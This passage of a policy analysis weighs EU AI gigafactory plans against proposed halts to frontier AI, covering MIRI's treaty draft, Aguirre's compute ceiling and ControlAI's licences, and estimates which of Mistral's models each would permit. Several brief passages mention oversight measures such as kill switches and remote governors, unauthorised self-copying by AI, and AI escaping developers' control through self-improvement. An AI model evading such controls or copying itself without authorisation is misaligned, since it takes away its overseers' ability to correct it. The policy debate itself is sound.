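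Only €1 billion of the EU's possible €5 billion share is available under the current budget, and it covers the first phase of all seven projects. The remaining €4 billion depends on the unsettled 2028–2034 budget and on the EU setting up a successor to EuroHPC. Planned first-phase funding for a large site is €400 million, half from the EU and half from the states, or about €80 million a year over five years. A bidder planning a site worth several billion euros has to find investors who believe the rest of the public funding will come.

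Even the full €30 billion is small beside American spending. Large US technology companies plan to spend more than $600 billion on data centres this year, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*. At that rate, they spend about €30 billion in less than three weeks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Europe because the American figure includes ordinary cloud services and European companies also build data centres without EU help. But it also favours Europe in one respect, because it sets a single year of American spending against a European programme that runs for several years.

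### Late bids and doubtful customers

EuroHPC had not received any bids for the AI gigafactories by 22 October, three weeks before the original deadline of 12 November, according to sources cited in Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). The deadline then moved to 3 December. On 5 November EuroHPC gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027, so that member states could complete their national budget procedures and commit their share, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bidders for the large sites later got until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

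No final count of bids is possible before those dates. The zero in October is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because consortia often submit shortly before a deadline and have no reason to show their offer early. EuroHPC also told bidders in November that it would disregard all drafts and finished bids already in its system, and that they had to resubmit through new links. Still, 77 proposals do not guarantee seven bankable projects, because an expression of interest costs almost nothing, while a bid commits companies to billions.

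České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that wants to build a gigafactory near Prague, has complained openly about delays. Jan Kavalírek, who handles regulation for the project, told the Czech news site Lupa.cz (*Sliby vs. realita*) that such a complex undertaking needs predictability and clear rules, and that another unexpected delay did not look very professional. The company is already building the data centre and will operate it even if its bid fails. This is good for European computing capacity, but it raises the question of how much the EU money would add at that site.

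Three participants in the application process had a more basic objection, according to Fakti.bg. They doubt there are enough customers, because very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They have an interest in saying so, since doubts about demand are an argument for more public money. But the objection is plausible, since a company that wants to use AI can buy access to a finished model. However, the Spanish company Multiverse Computing and the German company Polarise have signed agreements with České Radiokomunikace and together want to take tens of megawatts from its site. A medium gigafactory needs at least 120 megawatts for its computing equipment in the second phase, so two customers could use a noticeable part of that capacity.

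The experts quoted by Fakti.bg also dislike a rule that, as they describe it, splits capacity equally between training models and using them. They put actual demand at 30 percent for training and 70 percent for use. But under the tender specifications, the split applies only to the computing time that the EU and the states buy, and the consortium can sell the rest as it likes. At medium sites, half of the public time is for development platforms, where users build, train and adapt models, and half is for ready-made AI services. At large sites, 60 percent is for development platforms and 40 percent for services. The development platforms can also run finished models, and the public buyers may change the proportions in later contracts. The rule could leave public buyers with time they do not need, but it is unlikely to ruin a gigafactory.

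### Would the gigafactories be big enough?

An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. An H200 is about as fast, and its main difference is that it has more memory. Large training runs use only part of that speed because chips wait for data and for one another. The following estimates assume that a run reaches 40 percent of that speed and uses the entire installation for 100 days.

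| Installation | H100-equivalents | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Mistral used for Large 3 | about 3,000 | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Large gigafactory, phase 1 | 40,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Large gigafactory, phase 2 | 100,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |

Even the first phase of one large gigafactory could give a European lab more than ten times the computing power that Mistral had for Large 3. JUPITER could already provide eight times what Mistral had, if its operators stopped everything else running on it. That is unlikely because many research groups share the machine.

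Gigafactories would have the same problem. A consortium must make a best effort to provide a single undivided block of chips when public buyers want to train a very large model, but it need not break its contracts with other customers. The tender specifications also allow it to begin with a few big customers, such as specialised cloud providers. If those customers fill the site with everyday AI services, Europe will have more computing power but still no frontier model. The distinction between training and everyday services could matter a great deal in a halt, because a ban on large training runs would leave most of those services untouched.

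The number of chips is only part of what a frontier lab needs. The lab also runs many smaller experiments to find out which methods work, and it needs chips to serve the finished model to customers. American developers do this work on their own sites or under long contracts, so they don't have to negotiate for a 100-day slot.

### What remains American

Large 3 was trained on Nvidia chips, and the planned Czech gigafactory would also use them, although other parts of the project are European. The French company Bull is to have its servers for the project assembled at a Foxconn factory in Pardubice, in the Czech Republic, and is developing an open-source software layer for them.

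The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories, following a trade deal between the EU and the United States, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The letters make it more likely that Europe gets a place in the queue for chips, but they cannot bind the US government. If Washington stopped the exports, chips already installed in Europe would keep working, but a consortium that had completed only its first phase would be left with a third to two-fifths of its planned capacity.

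EuroHPC is much stricter about who controls a gigafactory than about whose chips it uses. European owners must control the coordinator that leads each consortium, the company hosting the site must be established in the EU, and its staff must operate the essential systems there. Bidders should have a European software stack running within four years of the start of operations. They may propose European chips if they consider them mature and competitive enough, but they don't have to. This may be realistic, since requiring European chips today would probably result in slower gigafactories, or none.

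American companies can also join the consortia, and the large American cloud providers can rent capacity and run it under their own rules. EuroHPC exempts those services from its sovereignty conditions, although it still wants the site to screen all end users. Some of the computing power in a "sovereign" gigafactory could therefore serve customers of Amazon or Microsoft, and the CLOUD Act may still apply to those customers' data. The consortium would get a reliable tenant, which it may need because so few European companies want to train models.

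Mistral also depends on American partners. It is a founding member of the Nemotron Coalition, an AI development partnership organised by Nvidia. When it raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, at a valuation of €11.7 billion, ASML was the largest investor, but Nvidia and American venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz also took part. These ties do not give the US government control over Mistral, and they are less serious than its dependence on American chips.

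An open-weight model does not remove this dependence for its users either. At one byte per parameter, Large 4 takes up about 1,050 gigabytes, and an H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory. A hospital running its own copy would need at least eight H200s to hold the model, and more to serve many users at once.

### The lag in months

xAI announced its 100,000-chip cluster in September 2024. A large European gigafactory does not have to reach that capacity until its second phase, which is unlikely before 2029, even if the EU agrees on its budget and the tender slips no further. That is a lag in computing power of roughly four and a half years. Private projects could get there sooner, so the estimate fits the public programme better than Europe as a whole. By the time Europe reaches 100,000 chips, the Americans will have had years to build something much larger.

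The lag in models is shorter, because knowledge spreads faster than data centres can be built. Researchers publish papers and change employers, and anyone can study an open model. Despite American limits on chip exports, Chinese developers have produced models that Ecosia preferred to Mistral's.

If Trump is right that the United States leads China by a year or more, and if Ecosia's experience is typical, Mistral is more than a year behind the best American models. Neither piece of evidence is strong, because Trump was boasting, Ecosia is a single customer with its own requirements, and Large 4 may be better than the models Ecosia gave up. A gap of about 12 to 18 months seems the most reasonable estimate, but 6 months or 24 would not be surprising.

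Europe's lag also depends on the task. A European customer may notice none when summarising documents or translating. The lag could be considerably longer for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, where the US government and the developers restrict access to the strongest models. American companies also use models internally before releasing them, as OpenAI did with the one behind most of the agents in the July incident. Europe is further behind these unreleased models than comparisons of products on sale suggest.

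A lag of 15 months means that Mistral can do today roughly what American companies could do 15 months ago. If those companies stopped, Mistral might catch up in less than 15 months, because it is easier to repeat what others have done than to do it first. It might also take much longer, if the last advances required the tens of thousands of chips that Mistral does not have.

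## What different kinds of halt would forbid in Europe

Whether a halt would let Mistral close its lag of 12 to 18 months depends on where the halt sets the limit. A freeze in place stops every developer at its current level. A common ceiling sets one limit for all developers, and those below it may advance to it. A rollback sets the limit below existing models, so their owners must withdraw or restrict them.

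*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an arms control precedent for each design in the notes to its draft treaty. The SALT I treaty of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet strategic missile launchers. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set a common ceiling of 150 kilotons for underground nuclear tests. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was a rollback, requiring the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

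For AI, the designs would work roughly like this:

| | Freeze in place | Common ceiling | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models | Stay in use | Stay in use if they are below the ceiling | Owners withdraw or restrict those above the limit |
| Developers behind the leaders | Stop where they are | May climb to the ceiling | May climb to a limit below today's best models |
| Research on algorithms | Needs restrictions, or abilities keep rising | Needs restrictions, or the ceiling has to fall over time | Same as under a ceiling |
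| Open-weight release | Only up to the developer's own level | Up to the ceiling | Up to the limit, but nobody can recall older copies |
| Large data centres | Run existing models and repeat training of familiar size | Train up to the ceiling and run the results | Run and train weaker models |

A freeze is hard to draft because someone has to define each developer's level. The new labs that Germany wants would have no earlier models to measure, so a strict freeze would set their level at zero and ban them from training at all. Giving newcomers an allowance would create a common ceiling for them.

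Research matters under every design of halt because a limit on compute becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a developer limited to 10²⁴ operations could, two years from now, match what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. A halt based on compute must therefore restrict research into better methods or keep lowering its limit.

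### A limit far below the frontier

Scher and his colleagues work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. Their draft, published in November 2025, has four main numbers:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations on post-training, which is further training of a finished model.
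- Every run above 10²² operations needs approval in advance.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

The 10²⁴ limit is deliberately low. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how many operations it would take to create superintelligence, and estimates that a training run at the limit would cost about a million dollars. MIRI would rather limit abilities directly, but developers can measure those only after training, when a dangerous model may already exist. Amodei's proposal has the same problem, because he prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. MIRI treats its numbers as guesses that negotiators could change.

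The draft combines two of the designs. Its limit for new models is low enough for a rollback, but its treatment of old models is closer to a freeze, because people may keep using models made before the agreement, including those trained with far more than 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling their current models, and Mistral could keep selling Large 4, but none of them could train a comparable model again. Incumbents would therefore have stronger products than new entrants.

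A European lab would also need permission from two foreign governments for most of its serious work. Under Article IV, inspectors from the United States and China must be at the training site, and both must approve in writing any run above 10²² operations. At 40 percent of full speed, Mistral's 3,000 H200 chips would perform that many operations in less than two and a half hours. Only the United States and China would sit on the agreement's governing council at first, each with a veto, though the council could admit others.

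The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Cheaper training particularly matters to labs with few chips. Monitored runs could use only methods on an approved list. The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and how to manufacture them, which would affect ASML. Even sales of chipmaking equipment between member countries would need the agreement of both Washington and Beijing.

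Open-weight models would face lighter restrictions. No article forbids a developer from publishing the parameters of a model it was allowed to train, and MIRI accepts that it cannot stop people from using parameters that are already public. Instead, the cap on post-training would prevent large modifications.

That cap leaves plenty of room for ordinary adaptation. Large 4 has 52 billion active parameters, so 10²³ operations would be enough to train it further on about 320 billion tokens. A hospital adapting the model to its own records would be unlikely to come near that amount, but a lab trying to give an old model substantially new abilities might.

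### A ceiling with room to grow

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute puts the limit a thousand times higher. Aguirre (2023) called for hard limits on the computation used to train and run neural networks that would still allow both general-purpose systems and narrow ones, which do a limited range of tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. A later version, in the *Appendixes* to his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, sets the ceiling at 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations a second for running a model.

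In Aguirre's example, the US government first asks all companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips manufactured there to stop any new training run that might exceed the ceiling. It then urges other countries to do the same, and may lift its own pause if they refuse. Within about a year, companies operating in the United States must register runs above 10²⁵ operations with an American agency. An international agreement and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency come later.

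The effect of this common ceiling depends as much on when it starts as on the number. The plan bans both training and using models above the ceiling until the countries agree to lift it. If an American developer had already passed 10²⁷ operations when the rule took effect, the ceiling would be a rollback for that model. Reaching 10²⁷ operations in 100 days takes about 290,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of full speed. Large American developers may well have that many by now, but they seldom publish how much compute they used for training.

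A model below the ceiling would still have to meet other conditions before it could be sold. Aguirre sorts systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence (expert-level performance). A system strong in only one needs no permission for training. If a system is strong in all three, a national authority has to approve its safety and security plan before training, and before release the developer has to guarantee a bounded risk of harm and build in a kill switch that nobody can remove. An open-weight model probably could not meet the kill-switch condition, because anyone with a copy can change it. Mistral might therefore be allowed to train a very capable agent but not to publish its weights.

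Aguirre also counts compute more broadly than the usual formula does. If a small model learns from the output of a large one, the compute used to train the large model counts towards the small model's total. If a European lab copied the abilities of an American model above the ceiling in this way, its own model would be above the ceiling too.

Aguirre's plan would regulate data centres through their chips. A cluster capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Mistral's 3,000 chips and every planned gigafactory exceed that threshold. Keep the Future Human also describes metered licences, under which a model stops working if the next signal is withheld. After the suspension of Fable 5, Europeans would have reason to ask who sends the signal. At first it could be an American authority or a company answering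 to one, though Aguirre wants an international agency to receive the data later and set the limits.

The campaign group ControlAI prefers licences to a single cap. *A Narrow Path*, its plan for avoiding human extinction from AI, aims for a response that would hold for at least 20 years and that countries would coordinate rather than have imposed on them. In a related policy brief, ControlAI proposes independent national regulators that would license developers above "certain compute thresholds and general intelligence benchmarks" and prohibit dangerous capabilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without authorisation.

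Such rules would set a common limit based partly on what a model can do. Mistral would presumably apply to a French or EU regulator, unlike under MIRI's draft. It could keep developing more capable models as long as it could show that they lacked the forbidden abilities. How capable those models could become would depend on the regulator, and on whether other countries' regulators were equally strict.

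### What the EU already requires

The EU's AI Act has a compute threshold, but crossing it leads to duties rather than a ban. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", according to the Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, test it against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and misuse (Insurance Journal, 2025).

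A developer can contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). MIRI's draft has no similar appeal for a model that turns out to be harmless, but its technical body may make advance exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it considers safe.

The EU also has a lower threshold. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The model's developer has to provide technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. MIRI's ban begins between the two thresholds, at a tenth of the compute at which European law presumes systemic risk.

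The same difference appears in the rules for modified models. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If Large 4 took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a third would be roughly 3 × 10²⁴. MIRI's cap on post-training is thirty times lower, and exceeding it would be banned.

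### Which of Mistral's models would be legal

Mistral has not said how many tokens it used to train Large 4. The earlier estimate assumed 15 trillion. With 30 trillion, the usual formula gives 6 × (5.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The estimate leaves out post-training and failed experiments.

The table applies the same 30 trillion tokens to every other model except the "successor", a hypothetical model with twice Large 4's active parameters and twice its tokens. All 400 billion parameters of the EUROPA consortium's planned model are assumed to be active.

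| Model | Operations | MIRI's draft: 10²⁴ | EU AI Act: 10²⁵ | Aguirre's plan: 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 3 billion parameters | 5 × 10²³ | Legal, with approval | Basic duties | Legal |
| Small model, 8 billion parameters | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | Illegal | Basic duties | Legal |
| Large 4 | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | Illegal if trained again | Basic duties | Legal |
| Medium 3.5 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | Illegal if trained again | Systemic-risk duties | Legal |
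| Successor to Large 4 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | Illegal | Systemic-risk duties | Legal |
| EUROPA's model | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | Illegal | Systemic-risk duties | Legal |

"Legal" in the last column means only that a run is within the compute ceiling. Aguirre's other conditions would still apply. If a run exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a company operating in the United States would also have to register it there.

The result for MIRI's draft hardly depends on the assumptions. Large 4 would stay within the limit only if Mistral had trained it on less than about 3.2 trillion tokens, roughly a fifth of the lower guess. The limit would also rule out some of the small models that Mistral released alongside Large 3, which have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Only the 3-billion model would be legal to train again with 30 trillion tokens, though the 8-billion model would also be legal with 15 trillion.

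Large 4 is closer to the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It would cross that threshold at about 32 trillion tokens, so if the guess is even modestly too low, the model would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. Medium 3.5 is more likely to cross it, although it is much smaller. It has 128 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, according to LabIndex's *Mistral Medium 3.5*, so training it would have taken more than twice as many operations as training Large 4. A limit on compute therefore favours mixture-of-experts designs like Large 4's.

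A freeze would hold Mistral to its own current level. If that level meant its largest training run so far, Medium 3.5 would set it at about 2.3 × 10²⁵, and the successor in the table would be illegal. A more modest successor, with twice Large 4's active parameters but the same number of tokens, would take 1.9 × 10²⁵ and stay legal. If negotiators defined the level by ability, any noticeably better successor would be illegal, however little compute it needed.

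A shortage of computing power would stop Mistral long before Aguirre's ceiling did. The successor would use less than 4 percent of what the ceiling allows, and training it on 3,000 chips would take about a year without interruption.

### What a gigafactory would still be for

At 40 percent of full speed, the 100,000 H100-equivalents of a large gigafactory's second phase carry out 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. These are the times for a single run that uses the whole site, with the chips that Mistral used for Large 3 for comparison:

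| Operations | Large gigafactory, phase 2 | Mistral's 3,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 4 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| 10²³ | 42 minutes | 23 hours |
| 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 10 days |
| 10²⁵ | 3 days | 96 days |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | about 90 days | 8 years |
| 10²⁷ | 290 days | 26 years |

Under Aguirre's ceiling, a gigafactory could still do what the EU wants it for. A lab could spend three months on a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations and still be at less than a third of the limit. The ceiling for running AI is 10²⁰ operations a second, which is exactly what the site's 100,000 chips perform at full speed. A single system that used the whole site to work on one problem would therefore be at the limit. Thousands of separate copies serving different customers would presumably not count together, because the limit applies to a single system.

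Under a freeze, the site could repeat Mistral's largest estimated run in about a week. That might help replace an old model with one of the same size trained on newer data, but it would not justify a site of 100,000 chips. Most of its capacity would go to running existing models. These could be European, or American if their owners were willing to host them there.

MIRI's draft would remove most of the reason to build such a site for training general-purpose models. The largest legal training run would take the site seven hours, so it could do more than a thousand a year, and a company could rent enough chips for one elsewhere. The site could still run old models, adapt them within the post-training cap and train small new ones. If the experts who put training at only 30 percent of demand are right, a gigafactory would keep most of its market.

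Europe could also work on narrow scientific and industrial AI. The draft permits and encourages research on drug discovery, materials, climate models and robots for specific tasks, and it leaves industrial automation unrestricted as long as the work does not advance general abilities. Snabe's plan for European industry to use AI could therefore continue even under this strict proposal. However, a specialised model that needed more than 10²⁴ operations would require an exception, which the United States or China could veto.

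The inspectors might limit the hardware itself. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so the draft allows its technical body to restrict those connections. A site slowed this way could still run finished models for customers, but it could no longer offer the single block of chips that EuroHPC wants for very large training runs. Scientific projects that also needed such a block would suffer unless the inspectors made an exception.

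Expansion would be uncertain too. The governing council could limit annual chip production to replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications". The EU wants more than a modest expansion, since its seven sites are meant to more than double their capacity between the two phases. Deliveries to member countries would normally be approved, but that would be of little use if factories weren't allowed to make enough chips. A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

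A full rollback would also withdraw the strongest existing models from use. Inspectors would then have to check which model a gigafactory was running, as well as whether it was training a new one. MIRI avoids this in its draft because controls on running models would be more invasive. The gigafactory could offer only models below the limit, and a European company could run many of those on far fewer chips. Copies of Large 4 would remain on private servers, where inspectors could not count them, so the ban would be easier to enforce against a gigafactory than against a customer with eight H200s in its own building.

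## The argument that a halt would freeze American dominance

No government has yet asked Europe to accept a halt. The most similar idea European companies and ministers have had to respond to is Amodei's pacing proposal of 12 September 2026, and most of them disliked it. Their objections suggest how they would react to a halt, although a halt would affect them differently from a slowdown.

### The European reaction of September 2026

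Mistral responded within three days. Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026) reports that it accused some companies of using the moment "to strengthen their market position" and of pressing for regulation that would give them an advantage, when the dangers of more capable models were already well known. Mensch replied to Amodei, "Don't pace", according to TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l'appello a rallentare di Amodei*. At the end of the month he told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", according to Constantin's *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026), which also reports that Mistral has no plans to slow down.

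Thanh Niên's *Vì sao châu Âu nghi ngờ lời kêu gọi giảm tốc độ* reports that Florence Loève, who covered the reaction for Reuters, found that wariness varied a good deal from company to company. The chief operating officer of Proton, a Swiss company that makes privacy software, distrusted the American calls and thought they were purely self-serving. Black Forest Labs, a German start-up that makes image models, objected to the method. Its head of public policy said that arbitrary regulatory thresholds separating large labs from newcomers would hold back open innovation at the frontier.

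The politicians mostly took the companies' side. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, told Reuters that the calls came from the best in the class, who were forcing everyone behind them to slow down so they could stay in front. Germany's digital ministry called a stop to AI development unrealistic and said that Europe needed digital sovereignty.

Europeans rejected the slowdown more firmly than oversight. The German government said it took the warnings "very seriously" and wanted international cooperation on effective supervision of the industry, according to stol.it's *Europa beurteilt US-Warnungen vor KI-Apokalypse skeptisch*. The EU announced that it would talk to developers about containing the risks. Some of the people in Loève's summary also wanted regulation, provided it followed European standards. Embedded evaluators would fit Germany's request, but the companies that committed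 to the idea in September, Anthropic and OpenAI, were both American.

Daniel Abbou, who runs the German AI association, said the discussion was irrelevant to European companies because they first had to catch up technologically. This is hard to reconcile with Lescure's complaint. A limit that applies only at the frontier would not require a company well behind it to slow down, while one that applies to everyone should matter a great deal to Abbou's members. Both men were reacting to a proposal that did not say how capable a model had to be before the slowdown applied to it.

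### The argument in four steps

Applied to a halt, the European objection goes roughly like this:

1. A halt fixes the present ranking of AI developers.
2. The companies at the top, and their government, draw lasting income and power from that ranking.
3. Without a halt, Europe would have narrowed the gap.
4. A halt therefore costs Europe more than it costs the United States.

Anyone who accepts the first three steps has good reason to accept the fourth, at least if "cost" means a loss of relative position. But the first three are separate claims, and some are better supported than others.

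### Does a halt fix the ranking?

A freeze in place would preserve American dominance, almost by definition. It could also widen the gap that customers see, because the leading developers have models they do not sell. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model did not meet its safety standards. If a freeze let developers keep models they had already trained, OpenAI could fix such a model and release it later, while Mistral would have nothing comparable in reserve.

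The leading companies could also use the months before a freeze to train more capable models. A company with 100,000 chips gains much more from one last training run than a company with 3,000. Negotiators could prevent this by setting a cut-off date earlier than the day they announce the agreement, but the leading companies would have strong reasons to resist.

A common ceiling greatly weakens the first step of the argument, because companies that are behind could keep advancing until they reached it. Aguirre's proposed ceiling is so high that Mistral would run short of chips long before reaching it. The current ranking would therefore last for some years, but the halt would not make it permanent.

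MIRI's draft agreement would fix the ranking of the models on sale at least as firmly as a freeze would, because it leaves the strongest existing models in use and forbids anyone from training an equivalent. The argument's premise therefore holds for the most detailed existing draft agreement.

Pacing could apply only to American companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as writing that regulation works best if it "targets all US frontier AI companies". Such a law would slow OpenAI and Anthropic and leave Mistral unrestricted, which is close to the opposite of what Lescure described. His complaint better fits wider versions of pacing, such as Amodei's second step, which covers frontier companies in all democratic countries. An American law could also apply to European companies if it made its limits a condition for selling in the United States.

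### What is first place worth once progress stops?

Europeans who worry about the ranking think that most of the money goes to whoever makes the models. A Mistral representative told mitk.am that much of the value stays with the developers of frontier technology and not with those who merely build on it. Mensch has warned that Europe would get only "second tier export versions" under licences costing trillions of euros, according to ITPro. He was describing a Europe that gives up on frontier AI while others continue. In a halt there would be no newer version for the Americans to keep for themselves, so the leaders would have to live off what they already had:

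| Advantage | Freeze in place | Common ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Continues, while spending on new models falls | Comes under pressure as rivals reach the same ability |
| Customers | Have no better model to switch to | Can switch to an equal one, if they are willing to adapt their software |
| Data from users | Help improve the products built around the model | Lose value as rivals gather their own |
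| Installed compute | Keeps running costs low | Matters more, because price decides more sales |
| Control over access | Stays with the leaders and their governments | Weakens as other countries train equal models |

A freeze could make the leaders more profitable at first. A hypothetical company with revenue of 100 that spends 50 on running its models for customers and 60 on research and training loses 10 a year. If the freeze let it cut research and training to 10, it would make a profit of 40 without selling anything more. The leading companies do spend heavily on the next model, and Anthropic has had only two profitable quarters in a row, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

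Whether that profit would last depends on competition. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google froze at similar levels, none of them could win customers with a better model, so they would probably start a price war. However, companies can also avoid a price war more easily when their products have stopped changing, because each can see what the others charge for much the same thing. Kaltheuner believes developers now sell their models below cost. If they do so to stay in the race, a freeze would remove that reason, and European customers might have to pay more for the same model.

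Open-weight models would limit what the leaders could charge. The ones Ecosia switched to would do its work as well in the fifth year of a freeze as in the first. The leaders could keep prices high only for work that no other model can do, which may be a valuable part of the market but is much smaller than the whole. Under a common ceiling, even this part would shrink as other developers caught up.

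The best point in favour of the second premise has little to do with revenue. The United States would keep its power to cut off foreign access to its models even after its profits from them had faded. In June, Washington cut off foreign access to a model that was already on sale, and it could do the same with a frozen one. Europe would then be worse off than it was in June, because the agreement would forbid it to train a replacement.

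But a freeze would also make Europe's fallback, a reserve of open models, more useful. Because the best models would have stopped improving, a stored copy of Large 4 would be no further behind them after five years than on the first day, except in its knowledge of current events. Europe would be permanently second. A government that mainly wants assured access might find this tolerable, but one that wants to build frontier models would have lost the chance to do so.

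### Would Europe have narrowed the gap?

Europe's shortage of computing power is a bigger problem than Mistral's lag of roughly 12 to 18 months, because the plans to add more computing power will produce results only around the end of the decade. Even if those plans succeed completely and Germany gets the three European frontier labs it wants by 2030, those labs would still have fewer chips than their American rivals.

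Mensch is more optimistic. In September he said that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next generation would close the gap "very significantly". Mistral presented Large 4 soon afterwards. In an interview reported by ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026), Mensch said that the model had needed only a fraction of the compute some competitors used and had beaten some of the main Chinese models in certain tests. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* also found it competitive with Chinese open models on several tasks, but not yet level with the best American systems. Those results were preliminary and came from Mistral, so they probably show the model at its best.

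Mistral is also now worth more than €21 billion, up from €11.7 billion a year earlier, and has raised another €3 billion, partly to buy computing power. That sum is very little compared with American spending on data centres. Research commissioned by CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members are mostly American, estimated that sovereign AI would cost the EU €115 billion over ten years. The members would rather sell to Europe than see it build its own AI, so they may favour a high estimate. Even so, the estimate is far below the "at least" €500 billion that von der Leyen mentioned in Dublin for technological sovereignty as a whole.

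The European position is also somewhat inconsistent. In September, von der Leyen told Europeans that they did not need to develop frontier technology to benefit from it, while others complained that a slowdown would deprive them of the chance to develop it. A halt would not take that chance away if Europe had already decided not to compete. The German plan and the proposed equity fund have since made Europe's ambition to compete more credible, but neither has produced a lab or a data centre.

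Recursive self-improvement could matter more than any of these plans. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development, the companies with the best models are extending their lead, and Europe will fall further behind however well Mistral does. A freeze would then stop the gap from widening. Mensch doubts that AI is slipping out of its developers' control. If he is right and progress stays ordinary, Europe has a better chance of catching up and more to lose from a halt. The third premise is therefore weakest if AI is speeding up its own development, which is also when the safety case for a halt is strongest.

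The gap between Europe and the United States could narrow somewhat by 2030, for instance from 15 months to 9, but it is at least as likely to widen. It would be surprising if Europe caught up by then.

### Who would give up more?

The fourth step follows from the first three only if Europe really would have caught up. Suppose a freeze began now and lasted until December 2030, and that Europe is 15 months behind today. Without the freeze, the American leaders would have advanced by 48 months of progress at whatever pace the frontier moved. The progress that European developers would have made depends on how far behind they would have been at the end:

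| Europe's lag in December 2030 without a freeze | Progress Europe's developers give up | Of which new to the world | Progress American leaders give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 54 months | 39 months | 48 months |
| 15 months | 48 months | 33 months | 48 months |
| 24 months | 39 months | 24 months | 48 months |

European developers lose more progress than the Americans only in the first row, and they would have spent 15 of their 54 months reaching abilities that American models already have. European customers can buy those abilities today, provided the US government allows it. Europe would lose the chance to own models with those abilities, which matters for sovereignty but much less for a hospital that wants a good model.

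In every row, the leaders give up the most future progress. They would probably also lose the most money. According to Karpf, Anthropic plans to tell investors that its potential market is over $30 trillion. Today's models could hardly justify that figure, and a halt would rule out better ones. American companies would also be left with data centres built for training runs they could no longer carry out.

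Europe would share that loss as a customer. If a halt prevented a 2030 model from making a new medicine or a cheaper industrial process possible, Europeans and Americans would both go without it, whoever would have trained the model. This is an argument against any halt, but it does not show that the United States would gain at Europe's expense.

American officials who want dominance do not act as if a halt would secure it. Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax that helped China. David Sacks, who co-chairs his council of science and technology advisers, told technology companies to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was "purely altruistic". Sacks shares Mistral's suspicion of the companies but wants the American lead that Mistral fears. Amodei wants pacing but opposes a halt, which is easy to explain if pacing does the leading companies little harm and stopping would harm them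 a great deal.

### Regulatory capture

The charge of self-interest is separate from the four steps, because a freeze could cement the American lead or help Europe whatever the motives of those who proposed it.

Kristian Kersting, who leads machine learning research at the Technical University of Darmstadt, called the American proposal regulatory capture, which means that an industry or its largest companies shape the rules to serve themselves and not the public. He objected to what he called "self-service with a safety label", saying that a handful of large companies wanted to decide for themselves what is dangerous and to be exempt from competition law.

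Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) explains how this could work with embedded evaluators. Anthropic accepts a burden voluntarily and asks governments to impose it on its competitors, which would give an advantage to whichever company can bear it most easily. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The newspaper also cites "Bootleggers and Baptists", Bruce Yandle's term for coalitions like the one that backed laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers did so because they sold more when the shops were shut. *Il Foglio* thinks Anthropic plays both roles.

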